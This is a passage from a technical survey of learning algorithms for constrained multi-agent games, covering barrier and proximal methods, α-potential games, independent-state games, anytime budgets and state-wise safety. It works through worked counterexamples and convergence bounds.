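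The simulations use two applications. In the pollution tax model, 2, 4 or 8 factories choose clean or dirty production in each step, for a profit of 2 or 4 respectively. If any factory chooses dirty production, the next state is polluted, and every factory pays a tax of 4 in that state. The shared cost counts clean choices, and a budget of 12 per episode acts as a minimum production requirement. In the energy market, each producer supplies 0 to 4 units in response to one of five demand levels, and total supply may average at most 16 units per episode. In both applications, the potential levels off and the constraint holds at least approximately.

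Jordan and colleagues conclude that the agents have reached constrained equilibria, but they plot only the potential and the cost. The potential can stop rising even if an agent could still gain by changing only its own policy. To rule this out, they would have to solve each agent's CMDP with the others' final policies fixed, as Alatur and colleagues do in every round.

### Staying inside the budget with a barrier

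In iProxCMPG, profiles tried between rounds may exceed the budget. Jordan and Kamgarpour keep every profile feasible by using a logarithmic barrier. Their algorithm is for static games and requires the playerwise concavity assumed in their existence theorem. For a single shared cost, each agent's payoff becomes

uᵢ(x) + μ log(b − C(x)),

where μ > 0 is a small weight. The second term falls to minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget. All agents add the same term, so the new game has the potential Φ(x) + μ log(b − C(x)), and simultaneous gradient steps by the agents amount to gradient ascent on this function.

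The main difficulty is choosing the step size, because the barrier becomes very steep close to the budget and a fixed step size could take the agents past it. The agents instead use a common step size that shrinks with the remaining slack, so that each step leaves at least half of that slack. They can all compute this step size if they observe the shared cost and have agreed on bounds for the slopes and curvatures in the game.

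The barrier keeps the agents slightly under budget, but at a point where the gradient of the new potential is zero, no agent can gain more than μ from a feasible deviation. With several constraints, the limit is μ times their number. In the two-agent game with μ = 0.01, the method can settle at x = y = 0.703, where the cost is 0.494 and the reward is 3.08. An agent that uses up the remaining budget there gains just under 0.01. Like the proximal method, the barrier gives all agents the same implicit multiplier, μ/(b − C(x)), so it doesn't settle at unbalanced equilibria such as (1, 1/2). However, if it starts at (0, 0), it stays there.

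Jordan and Kamgarpour set μ = ε and prove that at least one of the first O(1/ε³) profiles is an ε-equilibrium. They compare this with O(1/ε²) for similar games without coupled constraints and attribute the slower rate to the small steps near the boundary. The proof assumes exact gradients, a strictly feasible start, and, wherever a constraint is nearly tight, a direction that increases the slack at no less than a fixed rate.

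Jordan and Kamgarpour test the method in a cooperative game, where the product of two agents' contributions must be at most 0.15, and in a routing game, where five agents send traffic through a network in which two links have capacities of 2.7 and 7. In both games, the amount each agent could still gain from a feasible deviation shrinks to zero, and every profile along the way is feasible. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave Markov games and noisy gradients to future work.

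### Are the test games potential games?

Exact potentials are rare in Markov games when agents' actions affect the state and their rewards differ. The pollution tax model has none. Jordan and colleagues rely on a sufficient condition from earlier work. The model meets this condition because each reward is the sum of a state term and an action term, and the next state depends only on the actions. But the factories' policies may depend on the state, so one factory's pollution can change what the others do in the next step.

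We can test for a potential by changing one agent's policy at a time until we return to the initial profile. If the game has a potential, the deviating agents' gains must add up to zero, because the potential returns to its initial value. For example, suppose two factories play episodes that end with probability 0.1 after each step, and so last 10 steps on average. Both factories start with the policy of always producing cleanly.

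| Change | Value before | Value after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory 1 switches to dirty production only when the state is polluted | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Factory 2 switches to always dirty | 20 | 4 | −16 |
| Factory 1 returns to always clean | 2 | −16 | −18 |
| Factory 2 returns to always clean | 4 | 20 | 16 |

The gains add up to −18, so no potential function exists. One would exist if the factories had to ignore the state. Similar loops rule out an exact potential in the energy market and in the congestion game of Alatur and colleagues. Their grid world has one, because both agents receive the same reward. The convergence theorems therefore don't cover three of the four Markov games in these simulations, even though the algorithms appeared to converge in all of them.

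### Approximate potentials

In *Markov α-Potential Games*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) analyse such games using a function Φ. Whenever one agent changes its policy, the change in Φ must differ from the change in that agent's value by at most α. They prove that every finite Markov game has such a function for some α, and that maximising it gives an equilibrium up to an error of α. An exact potential game has α = 0.

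The approach is informative only if α is small compared with the agents' values. For congestion games, Guo and colleagues give an upper bound on α that falls as the number of agents grows and rises with the numbers of states and resources. If the agents almost share a reward, we can use the value of the common part as Φ. If each agent's reward differs from the common one by at most κ per step, α is at most 2κ/(1 − γ). In the pollution tax example, the four discrepancies must add up to 18, so α is at least 4.5 for any choice of Φ.

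Guo and colleagues study games without constraints. Das and Eksin, in *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential*, extend the idea to discounted games with any number of shared constraints. They show that an ε-equilibrium exists for every ε > α if some profile is feasible and Φ is continuous. The proof again takes the feasible profile with the highest Φ. A deviation that gained more than α would raise Φ above this maximum, which is impossible.

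Their algorithm is coordinate ascent with sampled estimates. An agent adopts a new policy if its estimated gain exceeds ε/2. After allowing for estimation errors, the true gain is more than ε/4, so Φ rises by more than ε/4 − α. This guarantees progress only if ε is greater than 4α. For rewards between −1 and 1, the algorithm then stops within

4mα′/(ε − 4α) rounds, where α′ = α + 2/(1 − γ).

With two agents, γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, this is 268 rounds. In the pollution tax example, however, ε would have to exceed 18, which is half the width of the range of a factory's possible values (−16 to 20), so the guarantee gives little information about the result.

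The factor of 4 comes from the thresholds that Das and Eksin chose. If the agents estimate values and best responses more accurately and set the threshold closer to ε, the same argument works for any ε above α. The agents would still need a feasible start, a strong Slater condition, a known α and an efficient CMDP solver. Das and Eksin report no simulations.

### How far the guarantees reach

The rates below leave out constants, which depend on the size of the game, the horizon and the available slack.

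| Method | Games covered | Who updates | What the theorem guarantees | Work for error ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate ascent | Markov potential games | one agent at a time | final profile is an ε-equilibrium | 1/ε rounds; 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁵ samples |
| Coordinate ascent with approximate potential | Markov α-potential games | one agent at a time | final profile is an ε-equilibrium if ε > 4α | 1/(ε − 4α) rounds |
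| iProxCMPG | Markov potential games | all agents | some profile is an ε-equilibrium, only in expectation when sampling | 1/ε⁴ gradient steps; 1/ε⁷ samples |
| Log barrier | static potential games | all agents | some profile is an ε-equilibrium, and all are feasible | 1/ε³ gradient steps |

Knowing that some profile is good isn't enough for the agents to identify which one to use. For iProxCMPG with exact gradients, the proof relies on a round in which the agents barely changed their policies. They could find that round by reporting how much each of them changed, but this requires communication. With sampling, the guarantee is weaker because it holds only in expectation. For example, an expected gain of 0.01 from deviating could mean a gain of 1 in one training run out of a hundred and none in the rest.

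All these methods require every agent to face the same constraint. In iProxCMPG, the agents must agree at each step on whether to improve rewards or reduce the cost. Jordan and colleagues suggest that agents with the same cost but different budgets could adopt the strictest budget. This gives a feasible profile, but not necessarily an equilibrium of the original game. Suppose agent 1 in the two-agent game has a budget of 1/2 and agent 2 has a budget of 3/4. Under the strictest budget, the agents may settle at (0.71, 0.71). Agent 2 can then raise the reward to 3.41 by switching to y = 1, which costs 0.71 and is still within its own budget. Playerwise constraints also cause a problem for coordinate ascent, because one agent's best response can push another over its budget.

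The agents must also all run the same algorithm, which Jordan and colleagues acknowledge may be a form of implicit coordination. An agent with its own interests may have reason not to run it. The two agents with utilities 2 log x₁ and log x₂, who share one unit of a resource, approach the equal-multiplier split (2/3, 1/3) if both follow the proximal method. But if agent 1 ignores the cost test and always increases its own use, agent 2 alone has to cut back whenever the total exceeds 1, and agent 1 gradually takes almost everything. The convergence theorems don't cover such behaviour.

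More recent work relaxes some of these requirements, but usually adds others. The primal-dual method of Feng and colleagues doesn't need a feasible start, but the two-agent game is a counterexample to its bound on constraint violation. The method in *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) doesn't need a potential, and agents observe only payoffs. After t steps, its error shrinks at nearly the rate 1/t^(1/4) with one payoff observation per step, and nearly 1/t^(1/2) with two. But the game must be strongly monotone and have linear shared constraints, which excludes games where agents randomise over finitely many actions.

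*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) comes closest to fully independent learning. Each agent observes the state and its own realised payoff, and updates its policy during a single run without resets. With high probability, the average amount that an agent could gain by deviating shrinks at a rate of about 1/T^(2/15) over T steps, down to a remainder that depends on α and other approximation errors. Halving the part that shrinks takes about 180 times as many steps. The result does not cover games with constraints, and the only constrained method in the paper's comparison of related work is iProxCMPG.

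## Learning in zero-sum games and games with separate state processes

Few Markov games have an exact potential, so the guarantees of the previous section don't cover most games in which the agents' rewards differ. These games are hard partly because the agents share a state, so each agent's behaviour changes how often the others visit each state. This difficulty disappears if each agent has its own state that the others can't affect. Two such agents with exactly opposed rewards can also learn under a shared budget, with a guarantee for finitely many episodes.

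### Agents that meet only through rewards and costs

*Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2008) studies games in which each agent i has its own state sᵢ and transition rule Pᵢ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ), but the agents' rewards and costs may depend on everyone's states and actions. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) gives the example of households with solar panels and batteries. Each household controls its own stored energy, but the price of grid electricity depends on total demand. Radio transmitters are a less certain example, because if failed packets return to the queue, interference from other transmitters affects the queue and the states are no longer separate.

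Each agent sees only its own states and actions. Its policy may not depend on the costs it incurs, because those costs could reveal the other agents' states. Rewards and costs are long-run averages. Altman and colleagues prove that a constrained Nash equilibrium in stationary policies exists under two assumptions. The first is that, under every stationary policy, each agent's state process has a single set of states to which it keeps returning. The second is that each agent has one policy that meets its budgets with a fixed slack, whatever the others do. The proof applies Kakutani's theorem to lists of occupancy measures, as in the theorem of Altman and Shwartz.

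The occupancy measures are simpler here. Let dᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) be the long-run fraction of steps in which agent i is in state sᵢ and takes action aᵢ. These fractions sum to one and satisfy

Σₐ dᵢ(s′, a) = Σₛₐ Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) dᵢ(s, a) for every state s′ of agent i.

The other agents' policies don't appear in these equations, so agent i always chooses from the same polytope. Because the agents' states evolve independently, the joint frequencies are products, and the average cost is

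Cᵢ = Σ cᵢ(s, a) d₁(s₁, a₁) × … × dₘ(sₘ, aₘ),

summed over all joint states and actions. The Markov game thus becomes a static game in which each agent's reward and cost are linear in its own choice.

The product formula doesn't hold for discounted costs. Suppose two agents both start in state 1, move to state 2 after one step and stay there, with a cost of 1 whenever both are in state 1. With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost multiplied by 1 − γ is 0.01, but multiplying the agents' normalized discounted occupancy measures for state 1 gives 0.0001. The product doesn't capture that both agents were in state 1 at the same time.

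The formula can also fail if the agents' states cycle in step, which the assumptions of Altman and colleagues don't explicitly exclude. Suppose each agent has two states and both start in state 1. Action A always switches the state, and action B picks the next state by a fair coin toss. Agent 2 earns 1 for each A, so it always plays A. Agent 1 also earns 1 for each A, but loses 1 whenever the two states match. If agent 1 always plays A, the states always match and it earns 0. If it plays B occasionally, the states match half the time and it earns almost 1/2. It earns more the less often it plays B, unless it stops playing B entirely, so it has no best stationary policy and the game has no stationary equilibrium. The theorem holds if we also assume that no stationary policy makes an agent's states cycle with a fixed period.

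### One program for all equilibria

Singh and Hemachandra show how to write the equilibria of such a game as the solutions of a single optimization problem. If the other agents' policies are fixed, agent i's best response solves a linear program. The dual of that program gives an upper bound on what agent i can earn. In terms of rewards (Singh and Hemachandra minimize costs), it has a number vᵢ, a number hᵢ(s) for each state and a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, with

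vᵢ + hᵢ(sᵢ) ≥ rᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − λᵢ cᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + Σₛ′ Pᵢ(s′ | sᵢ, aᵢ) hᵢ(s′)

for every state and action of agent i. Here rᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) and cᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) are averages over the other agents' states and actions. No feasible response can earn more than vᵢ + λᵢbᵢ. The combined problem is to

minimize Σᵢ [ vᵢ + λᵢbᵢ − Rᵢ(d) ]

over all agents' occupancy measures and dual variables, subject to the conservation equations, the budgets and the inequalities above. Each term in brackets is at least zero, and it is zero only if agent i is playing a best response. The stationary equilibria are therefore exactly the solutions with a total of zero.

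The total is also useful when it isn't zero, because a feasible point with a total of ε is an ε-equilibrium. The two-agent game of Alatur and colleagues fits this framework, since each agent can be given a single state. The lowest possible total at (0.6, 0.6) is 0.37, because each agent can gain 0.19 by a feasible deviation, while the lowest possible total at (0.71, 0.71) is zero.

The problem isn't convex, so a general-purpose solver may stop at a local minimum that isn't global. The user can detect this because the objective will be above zero. With two agents whose costs depend only on their own states and actions, all the constraints are linear and the objective is quadratic. Some algorithms solve such problems in finitely many steps, although the number of steps can be large. If the agents' rewards also sum to zero (R₁ + R₂ = 0), the quadratic terms disappear from the objective and the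 problem becomes a linear program.

Singh and Hemachandra apply the same construction to games with one common state that only agent 2 controls. Agent 2 chooses an occupancy measure d₂(s, a₂), and agent 1 chooses its action probabilities π₁(a₁ | s) directly. The joint frequencies are again the product of the two agents' choices, d₂(s, a₂) π₁(a₁ | s), and here the formula also holds with discounting. Agent 1's constraints are subscription-based and agent 2's are realization-based. The problem is quadratic if agent 2's constrained costs don't depend on agent 1's actions, and with opposed rewards it again reduces to linear programs. In a numerical example with two states and average costs, the solver reaches a total of zero. Agent 1 uses its whole subscription budget of 4, and agent 2 uses 2.48 of its budget of 2.5.

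### Learning when the transitions are unknown

These programs require a known model. In Etesami's algorithm, each agent starts without knowing its own transition rule and observes only its own states, actions and payoffs. At every step, it records the observed transition and moves its occupancy measure in the direction that seems to raise its payoff. It revises its estimate of the transition rule only when the number of times it has taken some action in some state reaches a power of two. To keep exploring, it must choose each action in each state with at least a small frequency δ.

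After T steps of a single run, the average amount that an agent could have gained by using one fixed policy throughout is of order 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors and the effect of the exploration floor. The bound depends on the sizes of the individual state spaces. Ten agents with ten states each have ten billion joint states, but no agent has to visit them all. With two states and two actions per agent, an expected time of at most 2 steps to visit both states, and δ = 0.1, the guarantee applies only after about 655 million steps.

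The average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Finding a Nash equilibrium remains PPAD-hard even when the transitions are known. Etesami proves convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium only for games with a unique equilibrium towards which the agents' payoff gradients always point, and gives no rate.

The algorithm doesn't handle cost budgets. If an agent's costs depended only on its own states and actions, a budget would add one linear inequality to its polytope. An extension to this case seems feasible, although the agent might exceed the budget while learning its transitions. If its costs depended on the other agents, the polytope would change as they learned, and the comparison with one fixed policy would no longer be well defined.

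### Opposed rewards and a shared budget

*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) does include a budget. Two agents, each with its own states and unknown transition rule, play T episodes of L steps. Agent 1 tries to minimize the total reward and agent 2 to maximize it. The reward function rₜ may depend on both agents' states and actions, and it may change arbitrarily between episodes. The agents learn rₜ only at the end of episode t.

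Both agents have to satisfy the shared constraint

g(d₁) + h(d₂) ≤ b,

where g(d₁) is the expected cost of agent 1's behaviour and h(d₂) that of agent 2's. Ding and colleagues call the functions behind g and h utilities, but they act as costs. They vary randomly from episode to episode around fixed means. They can't be adversarial like the rewards, because then no algorithm can ensure that both regret and constraint violation grow more slowly than T, even against a fixed opponent.

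Each state belongs to one step of the episode, so d₁ and d₂ give the probabilities of states and actions at each step. The expected reward rₜ(d₁, d₂) is then linear in each agent's occupancy measure. Looking back after T episodes, the constrained saddle-point problem is

min over d₁, max over d₂ of Σₜ rₜ(d₁, d₂), subject to g(d₁) + h(d₂) ≤ b.

The feasible region is convex because the two costs are added, not multiplied. Rosen's theorem therefore guarantees a constrained Nash equilibrium if at least one pair of policies is feasible. Ding and colleagues assume that some pair has slack. This is much weaker than the strong Slater condition, and it still allows for the possibility that one agent can use up the whole budget alone.

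When agents in a zero-sum game share a budget, the equilibria need not all have the same value, as they do in ordinary zero-sum games. Suppose agents 1 and 2 choose action 2 with probabilities x and y, agent 1 pays agent 2 the amount (1 + y − x)/2, and x + y may be at most 1. Both agents want to choose action 2 as often as possible, so every split with x + y = 1 is an equilibrium, and the payment can be anything from 0 to 1. Whichever agent commits first takes the whole budget, so the payment is 0 if agent 1 goes first and 1 if agent 2 does.

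### The generalized Lagrangian

The usual Lagrangian, r + λ(g + h − b), doesn't work for both agents. The penalty would deter agent 1, who minimizes, but agent 2 maximizes and would be rewarded for overspending. Ding and colleagues therefore use two penalty terms with opposite signs:

r(d₁, d₂) + λ(g(d₁) + h(d̂₂) − b) − λ(g(d̂₁) + h(d₂) − b).

The hats mark the current estimates, which are held fixed, so each agent pays only for the cost it can change. Both face the same multiplier λ. Before each episode, the algorithm carries out these steps:

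1. Each agent uses the transitions it has observed to form a set of plausible transition rules, which it updates only when the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled. With high probability, the true rule is in this set. The agent may choose any occupancy measure that is possible under some rule in the set.
2. Each agent takes a mirror-descent step, which improves its part of the Lagrangian but penalizes moving far from its previous occupancy measure. With one state and known transitions, this means multiplying each action's probability by an exponential of its score and rescaling. The agent first mixes in a little uniform behaviour so that no probability reaches zero.
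3. The multiplier changes to λₜ = max{0, λₜ₋₁ + g(d̂₁) + h(d̂₂) − b}, where the costs are those revealed after the previous episode. This is a projected gradient step.

The algorithm multiplies the rewards by V = L√T, so a unit of cost has weight λ/V relative to a unit of reward. Each agent's update uses the other's occupancy measure, and the multiplier update uses both agents' costs, so the agents don't learn independently.

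### What the bounds say about play

Let (d₁*, d₂*) be a constrained Nash equilibrium of the game with the summed rewards. Ding and colleagues define the regret and the violation as

Regret(T) = Σₜ [ rₜ(d₁ᵗ, d₂*) − rₜ(d₁*, d₂ᵗ) ],

Violation(T) = max{0, Σₜ [ gₜ(d₁ᵗ) + hₜ(d₂ᵗ) − b ]}.

If the agents have S₁ and S₂ states and A₁ and A₂ actions, both quantities are, with high probability, at most of order

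(S₁ + S₂) L √(T(A₁ + A₂)),

apart from logarithmic factors. The averages per episode therefore shrink like 1/√T. With ten states and two actions per agent and L = 5, the bound on the average is 200/√T without constants and logarithms, so it takes four million episodes to reach 0.1.

The regret bound alone does not guarantee that the agents approach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, agent 2 receives 1 if the two choices match and 0 otherwise, and at equilibrium both agents choose each action with probability 1/2. Every policy gives 1/2 against an equilibrium opponent, so the regret is zero even if both agents always choose action 1, which is not an equilibrium. However, the proof supports a stronger statement, because it only requires the comparison pair to meet the budget. A small extension covers all feasible pairs at once. If the rewards are the same in every episode, this implies that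 the agents' average occupancy measures form an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium with equal multipliers. Each agent can average its own occupancy measures separately, because separate averaging does not affect a sum of costs, although it can affect the product xy.

The policies in individual episodes can be much worse than the average. The violation is defined by summing over episodes and then taking the maximum with zero, so slack in one episode offsets overspending in another. This happens in the game with payment (1 + y − x)/2. Both agents start at 1/2, so their total cost equals the budget of 1, but the price starts at zero and both choose action 2 more often. The price then rises until their total cost falls below the budget, and the cycle repeats. With T = 10,000 and the step sizes from the theorem, a cycle takes about 900 episodes. The total cost first peaks at about 1.34,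 and its peaks are still near 1.2 at the end. The violation never exceeds about 100, but the overspending adds up to nearly 900 when slack is not subtracted. For larger T the swings are just as large, so the overspending grows in proportion to T.

A stricter measure sums max{0, cost − b} over the episodes, so episodes with costs below b can't offset violations in others. For single agents, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that a primal-dual method keeps both regret and this stricter violation to order K^(13/14) after K episodes. Halving the bound on either average therefore takes about 16,000 times as many episodes. Limiting violations more tightly can also reduce reward. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) constructs two single-agent problems with one state and one constraint each. If an algorithm's violation grows more slowly than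 √T in one problem, its regret in the other must, with substantial probability, be of order √T/ρ, where ρ measures the available slack.

### Why independence is hard to remove

Even with separate states, the method of Ding and colleagues requires each cost to be a sum of separate costs for each agent. Energy use meets this requirement, but collisions between two robots don't, because a collision depends on both robots' positions. The expected number of collisions is a sum of products of d₁ and d₂, so the feasible region is generally not convex. The existence theorem of Altman and colleagues and the program of Singh and Hemachandra both allow such costs, but neither provides a learning algorithm.

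When agents share a state, their constraints contain products of their action probabilities even if the costs are simple. Suppose the agents enter a dangerous state only if both choose action 2, and being there costs 1 whatever they do. Let x and y be the probabilities with which they independently choose action 2. They enter the state with probability xy, so a budget of 1/2 requires xy ≤ 1/2, the same nonconvex region as in the two-agent game. More generally, each agent's conservation equations contain the other's policy, so the saddle-point problem no longer has fixed convex sets. Zero-sum problems with coupled constraints can be PPAD-hard when they are not convex-concave.

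Without a budget, agents in a zero-sum game with a shared state can work backwards, solving one small zero-sum game per state, but this method doesn't work with a long-run budget. Learning is also harder because the agents must estimate transition probabilities for every combination of their actions, and each agent's effective environment changes whenever the other updates its policy.

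## Constraints on every run, in every state and under an uncertain model

Almost all the guarantees so far concern an expected cost. At the best equilibrium of the two-agent game, x = y = √½, the agents meet the budget of 1/2 on average, but half of all runs cost 1. If the budget must hold on every run, the agents may never both choose action 2, so x or y must be 0. When y = 0, agent 1 earns 3 − x and prefers x = 0, and the same holds for agent 2 when x = 0. The only constrained Nash equilibrium left is (0, 0), and the reward falls from 3.09 to 3.

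A common signal no longer helps, because the coin-toss lottery worth 3.5 sometimes picks "both choose 2". In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove that for any randomised policy that keeps a single agent within its budget on every run, some deterministic policy also does so and earns at least as much. So when several agents have the same reward and see the same history, each can carry out its part of the best deterministic policy without a signal.

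When a budget must hold on every run, how much reward the agents lose depends on the size of a single cost compared with the budget. Suppose they play the two-agent game ten times with a total budget of 5. They can both choose action 2 in five rounds and action 1 in the other five. This earns an average of 3.5 per round, as much as coordinated agents can earn under an expected budget.

### Budgets that hold at every step

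McMahan (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, studies this kind of budget in finite-horizon Markov games. Let cᵢₜ be agent i's cost at step t. A joint policy satisfies the anytime constraints if, with probability 1,

cᵢ₁ + cᵢ₂ + … + cᵢₕ ≤ bᵢ for every agent i and every step h.

If costs are never negative, only the final total needs checking. The condition on earlier steps matters when costs can be negative, as with a fuel tank, where refuelling counts as a negative cost. Costs of 6, −5 and 4 add up to 5, but a vehicle with a tank of 5 runs out of fuel on the first leg.

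An anytime-constrained equilibrium is a feasible joint policy from which no agent can gain by a feasible deviation. McMahan counts a deviation as feasible only if it keeps every agent within budget, not just the one deviating. Separate budgets therefore act like a shared constraint, and extra equilibria can appear.

A single agent gains nothing from memory under an expected budget, but under an anytime budget it has to remember its accumulated cost. Suppose the budget is 1 and the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the second step, a risky action has reward 10 and cost 1, while a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0. An agent that takes the risky action only when the first step cost 0 gets an average reward of 5 and never exceeds the budget. An agent that forgets the first cost has to choose the safe action every time, so it gets no reward. Tightening an expected budget until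 no run of a memoryless policy exceeds the original budget also reduces the reward to 0. McMahan and Zhu prove that the reward lost by forgetting past costs and the reward lost by tightening an expected budget can both be arbitrarily large.

They also show that the best reward can jump when the budget changes slightly. In the two-agent game, the best reward is 3 for every budget from 0 to just below 1, and 4 for a budget of 1. Linear programs over occupancy measures can't reproduce such jumps.

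### Finding a feasible policy

Suppose agent 1 assigns a list of jobs, one per step, either to itself or to agent 2. Each agent's budget is half the total workload, and agent 2 has nothing to decide. A feasible policy exists only if some division of the jobs gives both agents exactly half. Deciding whether such a division exists is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. If the budgets only had to hold in expectation, agent 1 could meet them by tossing a fair coin for each job. McMahan proves that finding a feasible policy is NP-hard even in two-player zero-sum games with one state and two joint actions.

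His algorithm for finding one builds a tree of situations, each made up of the current step, the state and every agent's total cost so far.

1. Start at the first step with no costs, and add every situation that the agents can reach through affordable joint actions. A joint action is affordable if none of its possible costs would push any agent over its budget.
2. Mark every situation after the last step as a success, and every earlier situation without an affordable action as a failure.
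3. Work backwards. A joint action succeeds only if all its possible outcomes succeed (an AND node). A situation succeeds if at least one joint action does (an OR node).

For example, suppose the budget is 1 and every action in the second step costs 1. In the first step, a shortcut costs 0 or 1 at random, while a detour is free. The shortcut stays within the budget in the first step, but if it costs 1, any action in the second step brings the total to 2. Only the detour therefore keeps every run within the budget.

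The tree's size depends on how many different cost totals can occur. With 20 steps and whole-number costs from 0 to 7, each agent's total can take at most 141 values. Two agents then have up to about 20,000 combinations, and ten agents have up to about 3 × 10²¹. For a fixed number of agents, the tree's size stays polynomial if the number of digits in the costs grows at most logarithmically with the size of the game.

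McMahan also states that the method runs in polynomial time for any number of agents if the costs have a constant number of digits. This is false unless P = NP. Suppose one agent colours the vertices of a graph, one per step, with three colours. For each edge and each colour, there is another agent that has no choices, incurs a cost of 1 whenever an endpoint of that edge gets that colour, and has a budget of 1. A feasible policy exists only if the graph has a colouring in which neighbours always differ. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is NP-hard, although every cost is 0 or 1.

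### From budgets to permitted actions

Once the tree is complete, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov game with no separate budget constraints. Its states include the costs so far, and only the successful joint actions are available. The cost totals contain everything about the past that matters for the budgets, so the agents can solve this game backwards from the last step, which they cannot do in a game with an expected budget.

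The remaining difficulty is that whether an agent may take an action can depend on what the others do at the same moment. In the two-agent game with a budget of 1/2 on every run, the permitted pairs are (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1). Either agent may choose action 2, but not both. A common signal can pick a permitted pair, so McMahan looks for correlated equilibria. Let X be the set of permitted joint actions in a situation, and let uᵢ(a) be agent i's immediate reward plus its expected future value. A linear program finds a lottery σ over X with

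Σ_{a∈X} σ(a) [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0 for every agent i and every action a′ᵢ.

Forbidden joint actions get a payoff below all the others, so they don't count as attractive deviations in the program. This version gives a coarse equilibrium, and similar inequalities give a correlated equilibrium in which agents can react to their recommendations. In the two-agent game, the only solution is to choose (1, 1) with certainty.

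The computation takes time polynomial in the size of the tree. With expected budgets, finding a correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in one-shot games. So when there are few agents and the costs are small whole numbers, the problem is easier under the stricter constraint. Part of the difference may come from McMahan's rule that deviations must respect everyone's budget, because the hardness proof for expected budgets relies on agents having different constraints.

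### Nash equilibria may not exist

McMahan states that an anytime-constrained equilibrium exists whenever some joint policy is feasible, and that a Nash equilibrium exists whenever some profile of independent policies is feasible. The second statement is false. In one counterexample, two agents each choose 1, 2 or 3, arranged in a circle so that 1 follows 3. Agent 1 earns a reward of 1 if the numbers match. Agent 2 earns a reward of 1 if its number is one step ahead of agent 1's. The remaining pairs, in which agent 2 is one step behind, exceed the budget.

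- If agent 1 always chooses the same number, agent 2's best permitted response is the next number. Agent 1 then gains by moving to that number too.
- If agent 1 mixes two numbers, only one choice of agent 2 is permitted with both. Agent 1 then gains by always matching it.
- If agent 1 mixes all three numbers, agent 2 has no permitted choice.

So no Nash equilibrium exists, although both agents choosing 1 is feasible. The permitted pairs form a ring, and at each pair one agent gains by moving to the next, as in the counterexample with two arrows. Drawing one of the six permitted pairs uniformly at random gives a correlated equilibrium, because an agent told to choose a number can't change it without risking a forbidden pair. McMahan's proof constructs only correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, so it doesn't support the claim about Nash equilibria. If all agents have the same reward,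 the best deterministic policy is a Nash equilibrium.

### Rounding the costs

When costs have many digits, McMahan rounds every cost down to a multiple of ε/H and solves the rounded game exactly. Rounding lowers the cost of each step by less than ε/H, so the true total exceeds the budget by at most ε at any time on any run. If a credit is so large that the agent can't exceed its budget in the remaining steps, the algorithm replaces it with the smallest credit that has this effect, which keeps the number of cost totals finite.

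The approximation affects only the budgets. Any deviation that satisfies the original budgets also satisfies the rounded ones, so no agent can gain by deviating within the original budgets. If the rounded game has no feasible policy, neither does the original. The running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in (1/ε)ⁿ for n agents, as long as the largest cost isn't too far from the budget. With a budget of 1, nonnegative costs, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, each agent has 201 possible totals, which gives about 40,000 combinations for two agents and about 10²³ for ten.

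The agents can avoid the overspending by planning with a budget of b − ε. But the best reward can jump, so the smaller budget may greatly reduce the reward or leave no feasible policy, as in the example with the jobs. For single agents, *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives an approximation algorithm that also covers expected budgets and chance constraints, which limit the probability of overspending.

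### States that agents can keep safe

Many safety requirements concern the state rather than a running total. For example, robots must not touch, and a vehicle must stay on the road. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) studies cooperative games with such state-wise constraints. All agents have the same reward, the next state is a fixed function f(s, a) of the current state s and the joint action a, and every state the agents visit must satisfy h(s) ≥ 0 for a given function h.

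We could require every run to avoid unsafe states by giving each unsafe state a cost of 1 and setting the expected budget to zero. But then no policy has any slack, so Slater's condition fails and the bounds on multipliers no longer apply.

A state can also satisfy the constraint and still be hopeless. A car that is 10 metres from a wall, travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 10 metres per second squared needs 20 metres to stop. The agents therefore have to stay within a smaller region, a controlled invariant set, from which some joint policy keeps them safe forever. To find it, Li and Azizan use the safety value function

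V_h(s) = min over t ≥ 0 of γ_hᵗ⁺¹ h(sₜ),

where s₀ = s, the later states follow from the policy, and γ_h < 1 is a discount factor. It satisfies

V_h(s) = γ_h min{ h(s), V_h(next state) }.

If the agents stay safe forever, the discounted terms shrink towards zero, so V_h is zero (with the minimum read as a limit). If they ever violate the constraint, V_h is negative. With γ_h = 0.9, a violation of −1 counts as −0.9 if it occurs now and −0.53 if it occurs in five steps.

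Finding the safest joint action by comparing all combinations takes Cⁿ evaluations per state for n agents with C actions each. Li and Azizan let the agents improve their policies one after another, each taking the others' latest policies as given, which takes only C × n evaluations. For ten agents with five actions each, that is 50 evaluations instead of almost ten million.

The process converges to a Nash equilibrium on safety, where no agent can make the team safer by changing its policy alone. This equilibrium may not be the safest joint policy. Suppose two robots are carrying a beam towards a pillar and will avoid it only if both turn left. If their current policy is to go straight and turning alone would cause an earlier crash, neither robot changes its action. The algorithm then classifies the state as unsafe even though the team could keep it safe.

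### Separate policies for safety and reward

Li and Azizan's dual policy iteration gives each agent a safety policy and a task policy. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Improve the safety policies as above, and let S be the set of states where V_h ≥ 0.
2. Outside S, copy the safety policy into the task policy.
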